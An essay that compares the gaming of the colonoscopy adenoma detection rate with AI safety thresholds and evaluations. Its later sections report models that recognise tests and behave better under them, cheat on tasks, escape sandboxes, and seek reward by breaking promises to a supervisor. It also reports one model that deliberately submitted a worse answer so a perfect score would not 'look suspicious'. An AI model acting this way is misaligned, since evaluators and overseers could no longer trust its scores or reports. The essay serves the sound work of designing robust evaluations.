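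CMS objected that the rate depends on a doctor's patients, and cited differences in income, diet, education and race. The societies replied that the ADR covers only average-risk patients with a clean bowel, and that neither income nor the mix of men and women affects it. The claim about sex is hard to accept, because the societies themselves set a higher minimum for men than for women. They offered to develop rates standardised for age and sex, which would have met the strongest part of the objection. They were also right that differences between patients explain only part of the variation, since doctors' rates in Brand and colleagues' study differed far more than their patients' characteristics predicted.

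CMS also called the ADR an "incidence measure", meaning it reflected chance rather than the thoroughness of the examination. The repeat examinations are strong evidence against this, because they showed large differences in doctors' miss rates.

Another reason was that MIPS treats 100% as the best possible result, but no doctor can reach an ADR of 100% because many patients have no adenomas. The societies pointed out that CMS already gave full marks at 90% for measures of blood pressure and diabetes control. CMS could have set a suitable level for the ADR too.

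Finally, CMS wanted quality measures that matched its cost measures. Adams and colleagues reply that Medicare had begun scoring doctors on the cost of screening and follow-up colonoscopies in 2019, so dropping the ADR made the match worse. I think the societies have the stronger argument, because doctors who remove more adenomas generate more laboratory work, and a scheme that scored only cost could penalise them for being thorough.

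A more mundane explanation, given by a participant in a 2022 meeting, is that too few doctors had reported their ADRs for Medicare to set good benchmarks (National Quality Forum, *Gastroenterology Summary*, 2022).

The ADR returned through a registry run by the profession. CMS's *Calendar Year (CY) 2025 Finalized Merit-based Incentive Payment System (MIPS) Value Pathways* (2024) includes it in a new set of measures for gastroenterologists, whose 2025 results affect their 2027 payments. CMS's *2026 Finalized MVPs Guide* (2025) keeps it and lists it beside the colonoscopy cost measure, as the societies had wanted. But doctors need to report only four of the 13 quality measures on the 2026 list, so those with a low ADR can leave it out. At least one of the four must measure an outcome, but doctors can meet that requirement with hepatitis C cures or a survey of how well patients manage their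 own health.

### Thresholds in AI laws

AI laws use thresholds mainly to decide which developers and models they cover. New York's RAISE Act uses a developer's annual revenue. California's SB 53, as signed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in its most strictly regulated class. Crossing a threshold brings duties such as reporting incidents but does not by itself stop a release.

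Training compute is a proxy for what a model can do, which is a proxy for how dangerous it is. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes how a similar rule went out of date. In 1991 the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined as machines capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon became that fast. The government raised the limit repeatedly, and by the end of 2000 it was 85 billion, more than 400 times the original figure. By then, buyers could link many unrestricted computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, but limits of this kind stayed in force until 2006.

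A compute threshold can cover more harmless models as computing gets cheaper and miss dangerous ones as training methods improve. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year. After three years, a developer could match a model that once took 10^26 operations, which is California's threshold, with an eighth as many (1.25 × 10^25). The new model would fall below the threshold.

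Lawmakers still have good reason to use such a proxy, because a regulator can check a compute figure before release, much as police can enforce a speed limit more easily than an instruction to drive safely. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends that lawmakers state the rule's purpose in its text, regularly review whether the proxy still serves that purpose, and let agencies update the proxy quickly. After the US restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia designed versions that fell just within the limits, and the government closed that gap a year later. The specialist societies took nine years to make their latest change to the ADR minimum, which would be far too slow for AI.

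### Thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

Developers set their own thresholds in safety frameworks, which list dangerous abilities and the precautions each requires. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability, such as the ability to give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. A model with "Critical" capability also needed safeguards during development.

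*Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) examined the first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023. Anthropic committed to testing a model each time its training compute grew fourfold, and to having the right safety measures in place before scaling further. The policy defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation directly caused by an AI model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

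Kasirzadeh found no rigorous justification for those figures and warned that a company could argue for higher ones to put its model in a lower risk class. The word "directly" is also a problem because it excludes harms that have other causes besides AI, as most late harms would.

Anthropic has since replaced that version, but any framework of this type has the same gap in its evidence. The 2002 task force could at least compare its 20% minimum with the share of people who have adenomas. Nobody has comparable data on how much harm follows when a model reaches a given ability level, so developers cannot say how much safer a model just below the threshold is than one just above it.

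### Matching the consequence to the evidence

The more severe a consequence is for the person or company that faces it, the stronger the evidence for the measure should be. The table shows one way to match evidence to consequences.

| Evidence for the measure | Monitoring | Disclosure | Remedial action | Blocking release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible only | Yes | With a clear statement that nobody has validated it | If cheap and easy to reverse | Temporarily, if the possible harm is severe and irreversible |
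| Correlated with harm | Yes | Yes, with the margin of error | Yes, after looking for the cause of the bad score | Temporarily, while the developer gathers other evidence |
| Shown to move harm | Yes | Yes | Yes, including targets and payment | Yes, if the score is clearly over the line |

A regulator that blocks releases based on a proxy score needs evidence that raising the score reduces the harm, not just that models with bad scores do more harm. A developer whose model fails will change it until it passes. If those changes raise the score without reducing the harm, the model it eventually releases may be as dangerous as the one the regulator blocked.

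The ADR correlates strongly with later cancer, and the Polish study suggests that raising it through feedback probably prevents cancers. This evidence is enough to require retraining and perhaps to justify modest payments. Most AI safety benchmarks belong in the top row. A company with many past experiments could use a rule like Schultzberg's to decide which changes to release, but only for outcomes that appear soon enough to measure.

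### An example with costs

Suppose a developer has an update to an AI tutor and believes that one update in ten harms pupils' learning. Releasing a harmful update costs pupils the equivalent of $5 million. Blocking a harmless one costs $1 million in lost benefits, and blocking a harmful one costs nothing. The developer can also restrict the tutor to hints for a term, which costs $0.4 million either way and prevents 70% of any harm. If p is the chance that the update is harmful, the expected costs in millions of dollars are

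release = 5 × p

restrict = 0.4 + 1.5 × p

block = 1 × (1 − p)

The developer has an early test that flags 80% of harmful updates and 20% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 updates, it would flag 80 of the 100 harmful ones and 180 of the 900 harmless ones. A flagged update therefore has a 31% chance (80 in 260) of being harmful.

If nobody has validated the test, the developer might give it only a one-in-four chance of working this well. If it doesn't, it flags 20% of all updates, harmful or not. The chance that it flags a harmful update is then 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 20%, or 35%, and a flagged update has only a 16% chance of being harmful.

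| What the developer knows | Chance of harm | Release | Restrict | Block | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test result | 10% | $0.50m | $0.55m | $0.90m | Release |
| Flag from an unvalidated test | 16% | $0.81m | $0.64m | $0.84m | Restrict |
| Flag from a validated test | 31% | $1.54m | $0.86m | $0.69m | Block |

A flag justifies blocking an update when the test is well supported, but only restricting it when the test is doubtful. The choice also depends heavily on the costs. If a harmful update cost $50 million instead of $5 million, blocking would be the cheapest choice even without a test.

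### Acting before the evidence arrives

A severe harm can therefore justify acting on an unvalidated measure. If millions of people will use a model before anyone can measure its effects, some may be harmed while developers wait for proof. Kasirzadeh suggests that, until better tests exist, developers should have to show that their most capable models are safe. They would leave a wider margin below each threshold, test for longer, and release models in stages, starting in small, tightly controlled settings.

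Colonoscopy offers some support for acting early. If all clinics had waited for the first study linking the adenoma detection rate (ADR) to cancer, doctors with poor detection would have gone longer without a warning.

But the same task force also recommended that doctors spend an average of 6 to 10 minutes withdrawing the colonoscope. Rex reports that this rested largely on two doctors with low miss rates, who averaged about eight minutes. The recommendation may have been sensible, but two doctors were too few to show that. The Boston hospital's seven-minute rule later brought no significant gain. Randomised trials have since shown that longer inspection can raise the ADR, and the 2024 guidance recommends an average of at least eight minutes.

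An intervention based on an unvalidated measure can be worse than doing nothing. The heart drugs tested in CAST, for example, improved the proxy but killed patients.

Precaution can also prevent anyone from learning whether the measure works. If developers block every model that a test flags, nobody finds out whether those models would have caused harm. If the imagined harm is large enough, developers who decide by expected harm would block every model, including those that would have prevented harm.

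These objections are strongest against permanent bans. A temporary restriction is easier to defend if it has an end date and a plan for collecting outcomes. The tutor's developer could give the flagged update to a few randomly chosen schools, keep the old version in the others, and compare unaided test scores at the end of term.

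## How the colonoscopy measure can be gamed, and how often it has been

A doctor whose pay or reputation depends on her adenoma detection rate (ADR) could keep it high without improving her patients' care. She could stop searching carefully once she has found one adenoma, or decide which examinations count after seeing the results. If her clinic uses a related measure, she might also remove harmless polyps or misreport the size or position of a growth. Researchers have caught very few doctors doing any of these things, but they have seldom looked, and some of these practices can't be detected from the records.

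### Stopping after the first adenoma

Gastroenterologists use the phrase "one and done" for hurrying through the rest of the bowel after finding one adenoma. The ADR does nothing to discourage this, because it counts patients with at least one adenoma, not the total number of adenomas found. Suppose a doctor who searched properly would find a total of 75 adenomas in 50 of her 200 patients. If she stops searching after the first one in each patient, she misses 25 adenomas, but her ADR is still 25%.

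Fedewa, Anderson and colleagues (2019), in *Prevalence of ‘one and done’ in adenoma detection rates*, looked for this habit in New Hampshire's colonoscopy registry. They used 25,324 screening examinations that 69 doctors performed between 2009 and 2014. A doctor fitted the pattern if she had an ADR of at least 20%, the recommended minimum at the time, but averaged fewer than 1.5 adenomas in patients who had any. Five doctors did. (The paper defines the average over examinations with more than one adenoma, but then it could never be below two.)

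Five of the 69 doctors (7.2%) fitted the pattern, but doctors with an ADR below 20% could not fit it. Judging by the published spread of scores, about 35 to 52 doctors reached 20%, so roughly 10% to 14% of those who could fit the pattern did. No doctor with an ADR of 25% or more fitted it.

As Fedewa and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has validated a measure of "one and done", and theirs could err in either direction. The cut-off of 1.5 is the registry's average. A doctor capable of averaging 1.7 adenomas could miss more than a quarter of those after the first and still reach it. A careful doctor could also be wrongly classed as "one and done" because of her patients. Women have fewer adenomas than men, and for several doctors in the study, about 80% of patients were women. At the registry's average rates, such a doctor would have an ADR of about 20% and find an average of about 1.5 adenomas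 in patients who had any, so a little bad luck could lead to that classification.

Rex's 2023 review reports only one clear instance of "one and done" in the literature. The ADR was probably not the motive, because the doctors involved did not know that anyone was measuring it. US doctors are generally paid only for the first polyp they remove in an examination, so removing more takes time and earns them nothing. NEJM Clinician suggests that this flat fee might partly explain the habit.

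### Choosing the reason for the examination afterwards

From 2006 until 2024, the US specialist societies recommended counting only screening examinations. But some patients have two reasons for an examination, such as a man of 60 who is due for screening and also mentions occasional bleeding. A doctor who waits for the result can record the examination as screening if she finds an adenoma, and as an investigation of symptoms if she doesn't. Rex calls this "indication gaming".

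Suppose 200 of a doctor's patients are due for screening, and 60 of them also have a symptom. She finds adenomas in 30% of patients, both with and without symptoms, so her correct ADR is 30%. She finds no adenoma in 42 of the 60 patients with symptoms. If she records those 42 colonoscopies as investigations of symptoms, they drop out of the calculation, and her ADR rises to 38% (60 patients with adenomas out of 158).

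Rex and his colleague Ponugoti tested the trick deliberately. For patients who had both kinds of reason for a colonoscopy, one expert chose which to record after seeing the findings, and raised his apparent ADR from 48.4% to 55.1%. Removing about 12% of his screening examinations from the count would have been enough to produce that rise. In the Kaiser data, an ADR 6.7 points higher was associated with about 18% fewer interval cancers, but the expert's patients gained nothing because only the paperwork had changed.

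Medicare's version of the measure also depended on paperwork. Under CMS's *Measure #343* (2016), which set the rules for 2017, an examination counted only if it carried one of three diagnosis codes, such as the code for bowel cancer screening. If doctors documented a reason for not detecting an adenoma, the examination counted as an exception instead of a failure. The rules gave the reasonable example of a patient whose only growth was serrated, but their wording allowed other reasons.

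A doctor might also exclude a disappointing result by judging the bowel too dirty for the examination to count. Doctors grade cleanliness by different standards, according to *Rates of Suboptimal Preparation for Colonoscopy Differ Markedly Between Providers* (2014), which covers 1,649 screening examinations at one academic centre. But this kind of gaming is fairly easy to notice. Rex notes that a patient whose bowel isn't clean enough should have another colonoscopy within a year, and that US guidance expects at least 85% of outpatients to be clean enough. A doctor who often excluded results this way would therefore miss the 85% target.

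Even honest clinics can disagree about which colonoscopies to exclude. NEJM Journal Watch describes researchers who applied the exclusion rules from 30 earlier studies to the same 20,040 colonoscopies. The share excluded ranged from 0% to 92%, depending on the rules. A clinic should therefore set its rules before it sees any scores.

### Harmless polyps, size and position

If a clinic counts polyps instead of adenomas, its doctors can raise their scores by removing harmless polyps. Rex infers this risk from the incentive and cites no case of a doctor doing it.

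European guidance still allows clinics to substitute the polyp rate for the adenoma rate where they cannot easily link laboratory results to examinations, according to *A simple scoring system to estimate adenoma detection rate from polyp detection*. A UK and Irish working group would consider the substitution for units that have first checked that it is valid. In New Hampshire, doctors' polyp and adenoma rates had a correlation of 0.82, high enough for private feedback. The correlation might be lower if clinics paid doctors according to their polyp rates.

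Measures of serrated lesions often also depend on size and position. Fedewa and colleagues counted a hyperplastic polyp, which is usually harmless, only if it was larger than a centimetre, or larger than 5 millimetres and in the upper part of the large bowel. A doctor could make a 4-millimetre polyp in the upper part count by recording it as 6 millimetres, or make a 7-millimetre polyp just below the upper part count by recording it slightly further up. Rex warns that a target of this kind might lead doctors to draw the line between the upper and lower bowel where more polyps would count.

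A serrated measure can avoid both problems by counting only sessile serrated lesions, the main precancerous type, of any size and in any location. Anderson (2026) reviews New Hampshire data in which patients had a lower risk of later cancer if their doctors found these lesions more often. But the score then depends on pathologists, who often disagree about these lesions.

### What doctors do when they know someone is watching

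Two studies measured how much doctors' behaviour changes when they know someone is checking. In the first, the filming study mentioned earlier, researchers put video recorders in every examination room of one US institution and recorded seven doctors before and after telling them they were being filmed. An expert scored 98 recordings without knowing which period each came from (Philstar, *Colonoscopy quality up during video recording*, 2012).

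*Monitoring colonoscopy withdrawal time significantly improves the adenoma detection rate* (Vavricka, Sulz and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar study at a Swiss hospital. Nurses secretly used a stopwatch to time seven experienced doctors during 355 screening colonoscopies. The doctors then learned about the timing and performed another 203.

| | Doctors unaware | Doctors aware |
|---|---|---|
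| US filming study: average inspection time | 4.9 minutes | 7.3 minutes |
| US filming study: quality of examination, on a five-point scale | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Swiss study: withdrawals under 6 minutes, where the doctor removed nothing | 85.3% | 13.0% |
| Swiss study: ADR | 21.4% | 36.0% |

All seven doctors in the filming study scored better once they knew about the cameras, although the improvement was statistically significant for only four. The researchers did not measure the effect on the ADR.

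The Swiss study found a rise in the rate, and its data are compatible with an increase of about 7 to 22 percentage points. The study compared two successive periods, so something else may have changed between them. But fewer of the later patients were men, which should have lowered the rate. The effect is still surprisingly large, since the Boston hospital that openly timed its doctors saw no significant rise in the number of polyps they found.

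The Swiss doctors' higher score was genuine, because they found adenomas in more patients. It would mislead a clinic only if they went back to their old habits afterwards. A hospital that audited its doctors during one announced week a year might record an ADR of 36% when its usual figure was 21%. An ADR based on every eligible examination avoids this problem, because a doctor has to stay careful all year to get the higher score. Nobody knows whether the improvement under filming would have lasted once doctors suspected that no one had time to watch the recordings.

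### What protects the ADR

A pathologist decides later whether a polyp is an adenoma, so a doctor often can't tell during the examination whether the one she has just removed will count. That gives her a reason to keep looking. In New Hampshire, the median polyp detection rate was 41% and the median adenoma detection rate (ADR) was 23%, so a doctor who always stopped at the first polyp would often have found nothing that counted. An adenoma counts whatever its size or location in the bowel, so a doctor gains nothing by misreporting either.

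Doctors could game the measure by relabelling examinations until the societies widened its definition in 2024. Screening, follow-up and examinations for symptoms now all count, so it no longer matters which of them the doctor writes down.

The measure still excludes a few groups of patients. NYSGE (2025), a New York society of endoscopists, lists people with inflammatory bowel disease, inherited cancer syndromes, a growth already known to need treatment, or a positive result from another screening test. Adenomas are so common in patients with a positive stool test that these patients have a separate target of 50%. A doctor could therefore raise her ordinary ADR by leaving the stool test out of the record. That would be easier to check than a patient's mention of occasional bleeding, because the laboratory also has a record of the test.

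### Counting every examination

Widening the definition to include all examinations did not appear to make the ADR a worse predictor of cancer in one large study. *Time to Simplify ADR Calculation for Colonoscopy Quality Reporting* (Lee, 2023) summarises the study, which Lee and Corley worked on. It covered 1,046,916 patients of 487 doctors in four US health systems, all with colonoscopies between 2011 and 2019 that found no cancer. Compared with patients of doctors whose ADR was below 25%, patients of doctors with an ADR of about 45% or more had a hazard ratio for later cancer of 0.44 (95% interval 0.35–0.55) when the ADR was calculated from all examinations, and 0.43 (0.32–0.59) when it was calculated from screening examinations only.

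Nearly all the doctors stayed in the same quarter of the ranking however the researchers calculated their scores. Lee's health system, Kaiser Permanente, has since switched to counting all examinations, so it no longer has to sort them by reason.

Unlike the score that the societies adopted, the score in this study included patients with positive stool tests. This probably helps explain why the median was 36.3% for all examinations but 29.7% for screening. The same doctors would probably score somewhat lower under the societies' definition.

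Anderson (2025) describes a similar test in the New Hampshire registry. Among more than 32,500 patients, the all-examination rate again predicted later cancer about as well as the screening rate, according to GI & Hepatology News. The study included only patients with recorded follow-up at least six months after the colonoscopy, and people who never came back may differ from those who did. Anderson would also like the measure tested in more diverse populations. In Fedewa and colleagues' sample from the same registry, 96% of patients were white.

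The wider definition creates a new distortion by favouring doctors who see many follow-up patients. In the study that Lee summarises, the median ADR for follow-up examinations was 48.6%. In simulations based on the New Hampshire registry, MacKenzie and colleagues assumed that follow-up made up 25% of the average doctor's work, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. Two equally skilled doctors one standard deviation below and above that average would do 11% and 39% follow-up examinations. If the rest of their work were screening, their ADRs at the median rates would be about 32% and 37%, and only the second doctor would reach the 35% minimum.

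A doctor could exploit this by calling patients back sooner than necessary. Each extra procedure carries a small risk of injury, so this might be a more harmful way to raise the score than relabelling. Rex considers the overuse of follow-up colonoscopy well documented, although he does not attribute it to the ADR.

Adjusting each doctor's score for why her patients were examined would make the comparison fairer, but the score would again depend on what she wrote down. She could raise it by recording a follow-up examination as screening, because she would then be expected to find fewer adenomas. A clinic could prevent most of this by recording the reason when the patient books, before anyone knows the result.

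### Counting every adenoma

The wider definition does not address "one and done", but counting adenomas per colonoscopy would do so directly. In the earlier example, the doctor with 200 patients averages 0.38 adenomas per colonoscopy if she searches properly and 0.25 if she stops at the first adenoma.

In MacKenzie and colleagues' simulations, the average count was only slightly better than the ADR at measuring doctors' ability. With a year of data, its correlation with true ability was 0.77, compared with 0.73 for the ADR. After adjustment for patients and small numbers, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.88. But each simulated doctor was as likely to spot a patient's fifth adenoma as the first. None of them stopped looking early, so the simulations could not show the average count's main advantage.

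The average count may become more useful as detection improves, because more patients will have a second or third adenoma for doctors to find. Suppose one doctor averages 0.5 adenomas per examination and another averages 0.75, which correspond to ADRs of 39% and 53%. MacKenzie and colleagues calculated that 200 colonoscopies by each doctor would give an 89% chance of detecting the difference from the average counts and a 78% chance from the ADRs.

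Anderson, Rex and colleagues (2023) point out in *Endoscopist Adenoma Per Colonoscopy Detection Rates and Risk for Post Colonoscopy Colorectal* that few data link the average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy to later cancer. Photographing each growth could avoid the cost of separate laboratory bottles, but Rex says some units still lack the means to do this.

Fedewa and colleagues conclude that their results don't support replacing the ADR. That seems right for now, given how few doctors fitted the pattern. A clinic that already links each growth to its laboratory result could still calculate both scores with little extra work, and look more closely at any doctor with a good ADR and a low average count.

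### Why few known cases are weak evidence

Relabelling is hard to detect because the patient had both reasons for coming, so neither label is false. Rex and Ponugoti also compared the screening and all-examination ADRs of 15 doctors. The two rates differed by 2.6 percentage points on average and by as much as 6.9 for one doctor, so a gap as large as the expert's 6.7-point gain would not be enough to identify a doctor who relabels.

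Careless inspection can also go unnoticed. In *Video-based Assessments of Colonoscopy Inspection Quality*, Duloy et al. assessed how well doctors exposed the folds of the bowel, cleaned the bowel and inflated it. Doctors with similar detection rates differed significantly in most of these skills. A clinic that looked only at the ADR would have missed these differences, though they don't show that any of the doctors were gaming the score.

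The link between the score and later cancer is better evidence against widespread gaming. If many doctors had relabelled examinations between 2011 and 2019, the screening rate should have predicted cancer less well than the all-examination rate, which relabelling cannot change. The two rates predicted it about equally well, with hazard ratios of 0.43 and 0.44. However, Kaiser used a program to work out the reason for each examination from several kinds of record, which may have undone some of the relabelling. The intervals around the hazard ratios are also wide enough that a minority of doctors could have gamed their scores without visibly weakening the link.

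Doctors also had little to gain financially for most of that time. Medicare's payment system scored the ADR itself only from 2017 to 2019, and the New Hampshire data on "one and done" end in 2014. Neither study can show how doctors would behave if much of their income depended on the ADR for many years.

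## Protecting AI safety scores from developers and models that know the test

Doctors have had little financial reason to game the adenoma detection rate (ADR). But an AI developer could lose a lot of money if a model fails a safety test, and can train the model to do whatever the test rewards. The model may also behave better when it recognises a test, much as the filmed doctors inspected the bowel more carefully once they knew about the cameras.

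### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern usually breaks down once people try to use it to control something. This became known as Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it, and the remedy depends on which one is at work.

A developer that releases the best-scoring of several models is partly selecting for luck. Suppose ten versions of a model all give harmful answers to 2% of prompts, and the developer tests each version on 500 prompts. Each version will give ten harmful answers on average, but the best of the ten will typically give only five or six, an apparent rate of about 1.1%. That version is no safer than the others, and a second test with new prompts would probably show this.

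The damage from selecting on noise depends on how large the biggest errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a score as the true goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the top scorers are still better than average, though their true lead is smaller than their lead in score. But if a few errors are far larger than the real differences, the highest scores come mostly from errors, and among them a higher score can even go with a worse true result. A model that passes every test by exploiting a loophole in the scoring program would have this kind of error in its score.

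A score may also track its goal only within a certain range. Training a model to refuse more requests probably prevents harm as long as most of the refused requests are dangerous. If the developer keeps raising the refusal rate, the model eventually turns away a teenager who asks for help with thoughts of self-harm. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to extrapolating beyond the data, and notes that the change in behaviour can be sharp and therefore hard to anticipate.

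Sometimes a score is correlated with the goal only because the two share a cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example that good answers might tend to be long because they contain more information. A developer that trains a model on a score influenced by length will get longer answers that are no better. The seven-minute rule in colonoscopy probably failed for a similar reason.

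The remaining mechanism is deliberate manipulation. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran during it, according to the Issues in Science and Technology essay. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* could ignore manipulation by the models themselves because the models in its experiments were not capable enough. By 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was counting models' attempts to cheat in its capability tests, and it warned that its monitor may have missed some. In one test that a set-up mistake had made impossible to pass, a model tried to cheat so persistently that it triggered a security alert, though it did no damage.

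### When maximising a proxy makes things worse

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth argues that targets fail in the way Goodhart's law describes only under certain conditions. He starts from a mathematical model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the things people value compete for limited resources and the proxy counts only some of them. In this model, maximising the proxy eventually drives everything it leaves out to the lowest possible level, because any resources still spent there could raise the score further.

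Neth illustrates this with happiness and beauty, but the same numbers could describe a safety team. Let x be protection against harmful answers, which the team's test measures, and y protection against lost skill, which it doesn't. The total benefit is x + y, neither can fall below zero, and the budget requires that

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

The best the team can do is 3.32 of each, a total of 6.64. If it maximises x alone, it ends with x = 4.25 and y = 0, a total of 4.25. That is worse than before if the team started with 3 of each, a total of 6, but slightly better if it started with 2 of each, a total of 4, even though it now ignores y, which matters as much as x.

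Maximising the proxy is therefore sure to end badly if it leaves out something that gets some attention today, and losing all of that attention would outweigh any possible gain in the score. This could well be true of a developer that might move its few people studying skill loss to work on benchmark results, but not of one that has so far done almost nothing about safety.

Neth's result concerns the long run, so improving a score a little may do only good. One remedy he considers is to stop as soon as the true outcome starts to get worse, but he points out that this can fail if the effects are delayed, which is a serious problem for late harms. A developer whose AI tutor weakens pupils' mathematics might keep improving the wrong score for three years before any exam results show the decline.

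### How developers can influence their scores

Without reporting any false numbers, a developer can choose tests that suit its model, train the model on similar tasks or publish only the good results.

The best-documented recent case involves Chatbot Arena, which measures popularity rather than safety by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 variants there before releasing Llama 4. Meta promoted Llama 4 with the Arena score of an experimental version tuned for conversation, which was different from the model the public could download. If 27 equally good variants differed only by luck, the highest score would be about two standard errors above their true level.

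In November 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety tests, for its model Claude Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that the model did not reach the company's stricter threshold for biological threats, but objected that nobody outside the company could tell what result would have reached it. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected that Anthropic reports how often the model recognises tests but says little about how this changes its behaviour. Neither objection is evidence that Anthropic manipulated a result, but a developer that sets no threshold in advance can decide what a score means after seeing it.

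### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, an AI model's recognition that it is probably in a test, makes a good score harder to interpret. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a containment test in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment that the model is supposed to stay inside. Mythos 5.2 overstepped its limits in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. But its outputs also expressed suspicion of a test more often than those of other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

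Awareness of being tested could explain most of the improvement if it was common enough in the containment scenarios, which is why cheema's complaint matters. In a separate audit of the model's behaviour, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states and found that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts. For three earlier models, cheema gives figures between 32% and 36%. Suppose Mythos 5.2 never overstepped in the containment scenarios where it was aware of the test. If it was aware in 43% of them, its rate in the others would be 3.1% ÷ 0.57, or 5.4%, still far below 39%. If it was aware in 90% of them, its rate in the others would be 31%, and most of the improvement would disappear.

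One way to measure the effect is to tell a model that it is in a test and see what changes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that offered a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. For Fable 5.1, the same line reduced cheating only from 57% to 53%.

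peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. Without the added line, Fable 5.2 still cheated less than its predecessor, which could be a real improvement or the result of suspicion that needed no prompting. On a programming task that was not designed as a trap but had exploitable flaws, Fable 5.2 cheated as well.

Researchers can also alter a model's internal awareness of being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that models did more covert harm when this awareness was reduced and less when it was increased. The method resembles the Swiss nurses' hidden stopwatch because it gives an idea of how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect that anyone is watching.

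Counting how often a model mentions being tested would miss most cases in which it recognizes a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes UK government tests of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and said so in 11% of interactions.

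### Training that teaches models to please the grader

During training, an automated grader scores a model's answers, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The model may learn to do what the developer intended, or it may learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second outcome reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards good behaviour, both kinds of model act the same way, so an ordinary test can't tell them apart.

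To separate them, the researchers changed what a model believed about its grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on invented documents saying the reverse. Both copies then had to choose, in a programming task, between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing the work.

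| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each figure comes from about 300 runs. One copy broke its promise almost ten times as often as the other, though they differed only in what they had learned about the grader and the leadership. A developer that saw only the 9% figure might conclude that the late version was fairly honest.

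These versions had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. In a broader set of 14 coding tests, the later versions also sided more with the grader on average, but the strength of the trend varied by test.

The researchers taught the beliefs through training because a model that reads about a grader's preference in its instructions may suspect a test. In one example they give, OpenAI's gpt-5.5 noticed a conflict between its grader and its user, treated it as a test and sided with the user. In another, which they cite from an Anthropic system card, a Claude Mythos model had gained access to the correct answers but deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

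Reward-seeking also makes bad behaviour harder to train away. A developer that finds bad behaviour in a test normally trains the model against it, but a reward-seeking model might learn only what that test rewards.

### A checklist of protections

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) considers some distortion unavoidable because of the nature of metrics. Anyone who uses the protections below should therefore also watch for signs that they have stopped working.

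| Protection | Main cost | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Independent confirmation of results | Time, fees and access to an unreleased model | The outside testers never contradict the developer |
| Undisclosed and rotating tests | New questions each round, and scores that are harder to compare over time | Models do much better on old questions than on new ones of equal difficulty |
| Measurement drawn from ordinary use | Loss of privacy, and some harm occurs before anyone measures it | Test scores improve but the rate of harm in use does not |
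| Several measures with different weaknesses | More work, and results that conflict | One small change to a model improves every score at once |
| Preregistered reporting | Less freedom to respond to surprises | Planned results are missing from the final report |
| A paid attempt to game the measure before adoption | Fees and delay | A developer later finds a trick that the paid team missed |

The value of independent confirmation depends on the evaluator's access. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, examined Mythos 5.2 before its release under an unpaid agreement. METR could use the model and had some information from Anthropic. It drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit, and METR approved the final text. The summary concerns the model's ability to do AI research, so it doesn't confirm the containment score. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved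 Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026), a second news report, doesn't confirm the score either, because it relies on Anthropic's own account, as Pogorelec's report does.

Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside testers need to examine a model's internal workings, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Apollo tests models and would benefit from such access, but the figures for Opus 4.6 support its argument. Giving testers this access increases the risk that someone leaks or steals the developer's model.

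Keeping questions secret prevents a developer from training on the answers, but a model may still recognise the style of a test, much as Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests from the test conditions. Regularly replacing the questions helps reveal whether a model is familiar with the old ones. If it passes 95% of the old questions and 80% of new ones that human experts find equally difficult, the old score was probably inflated by about 15 points. The Issues in Science and Technology essay suggests two other warning signs: a sudden jump to near-perfect scores and a narrowing gap between the leading models.

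Evidence from ordinary use avoids most of this problem, because the requests are real and the model has no test to recognize. A developer could score a random sample of conversations, with names and other personal details removed. To measure lost skill, it would also need results from exams that people took without AI help.

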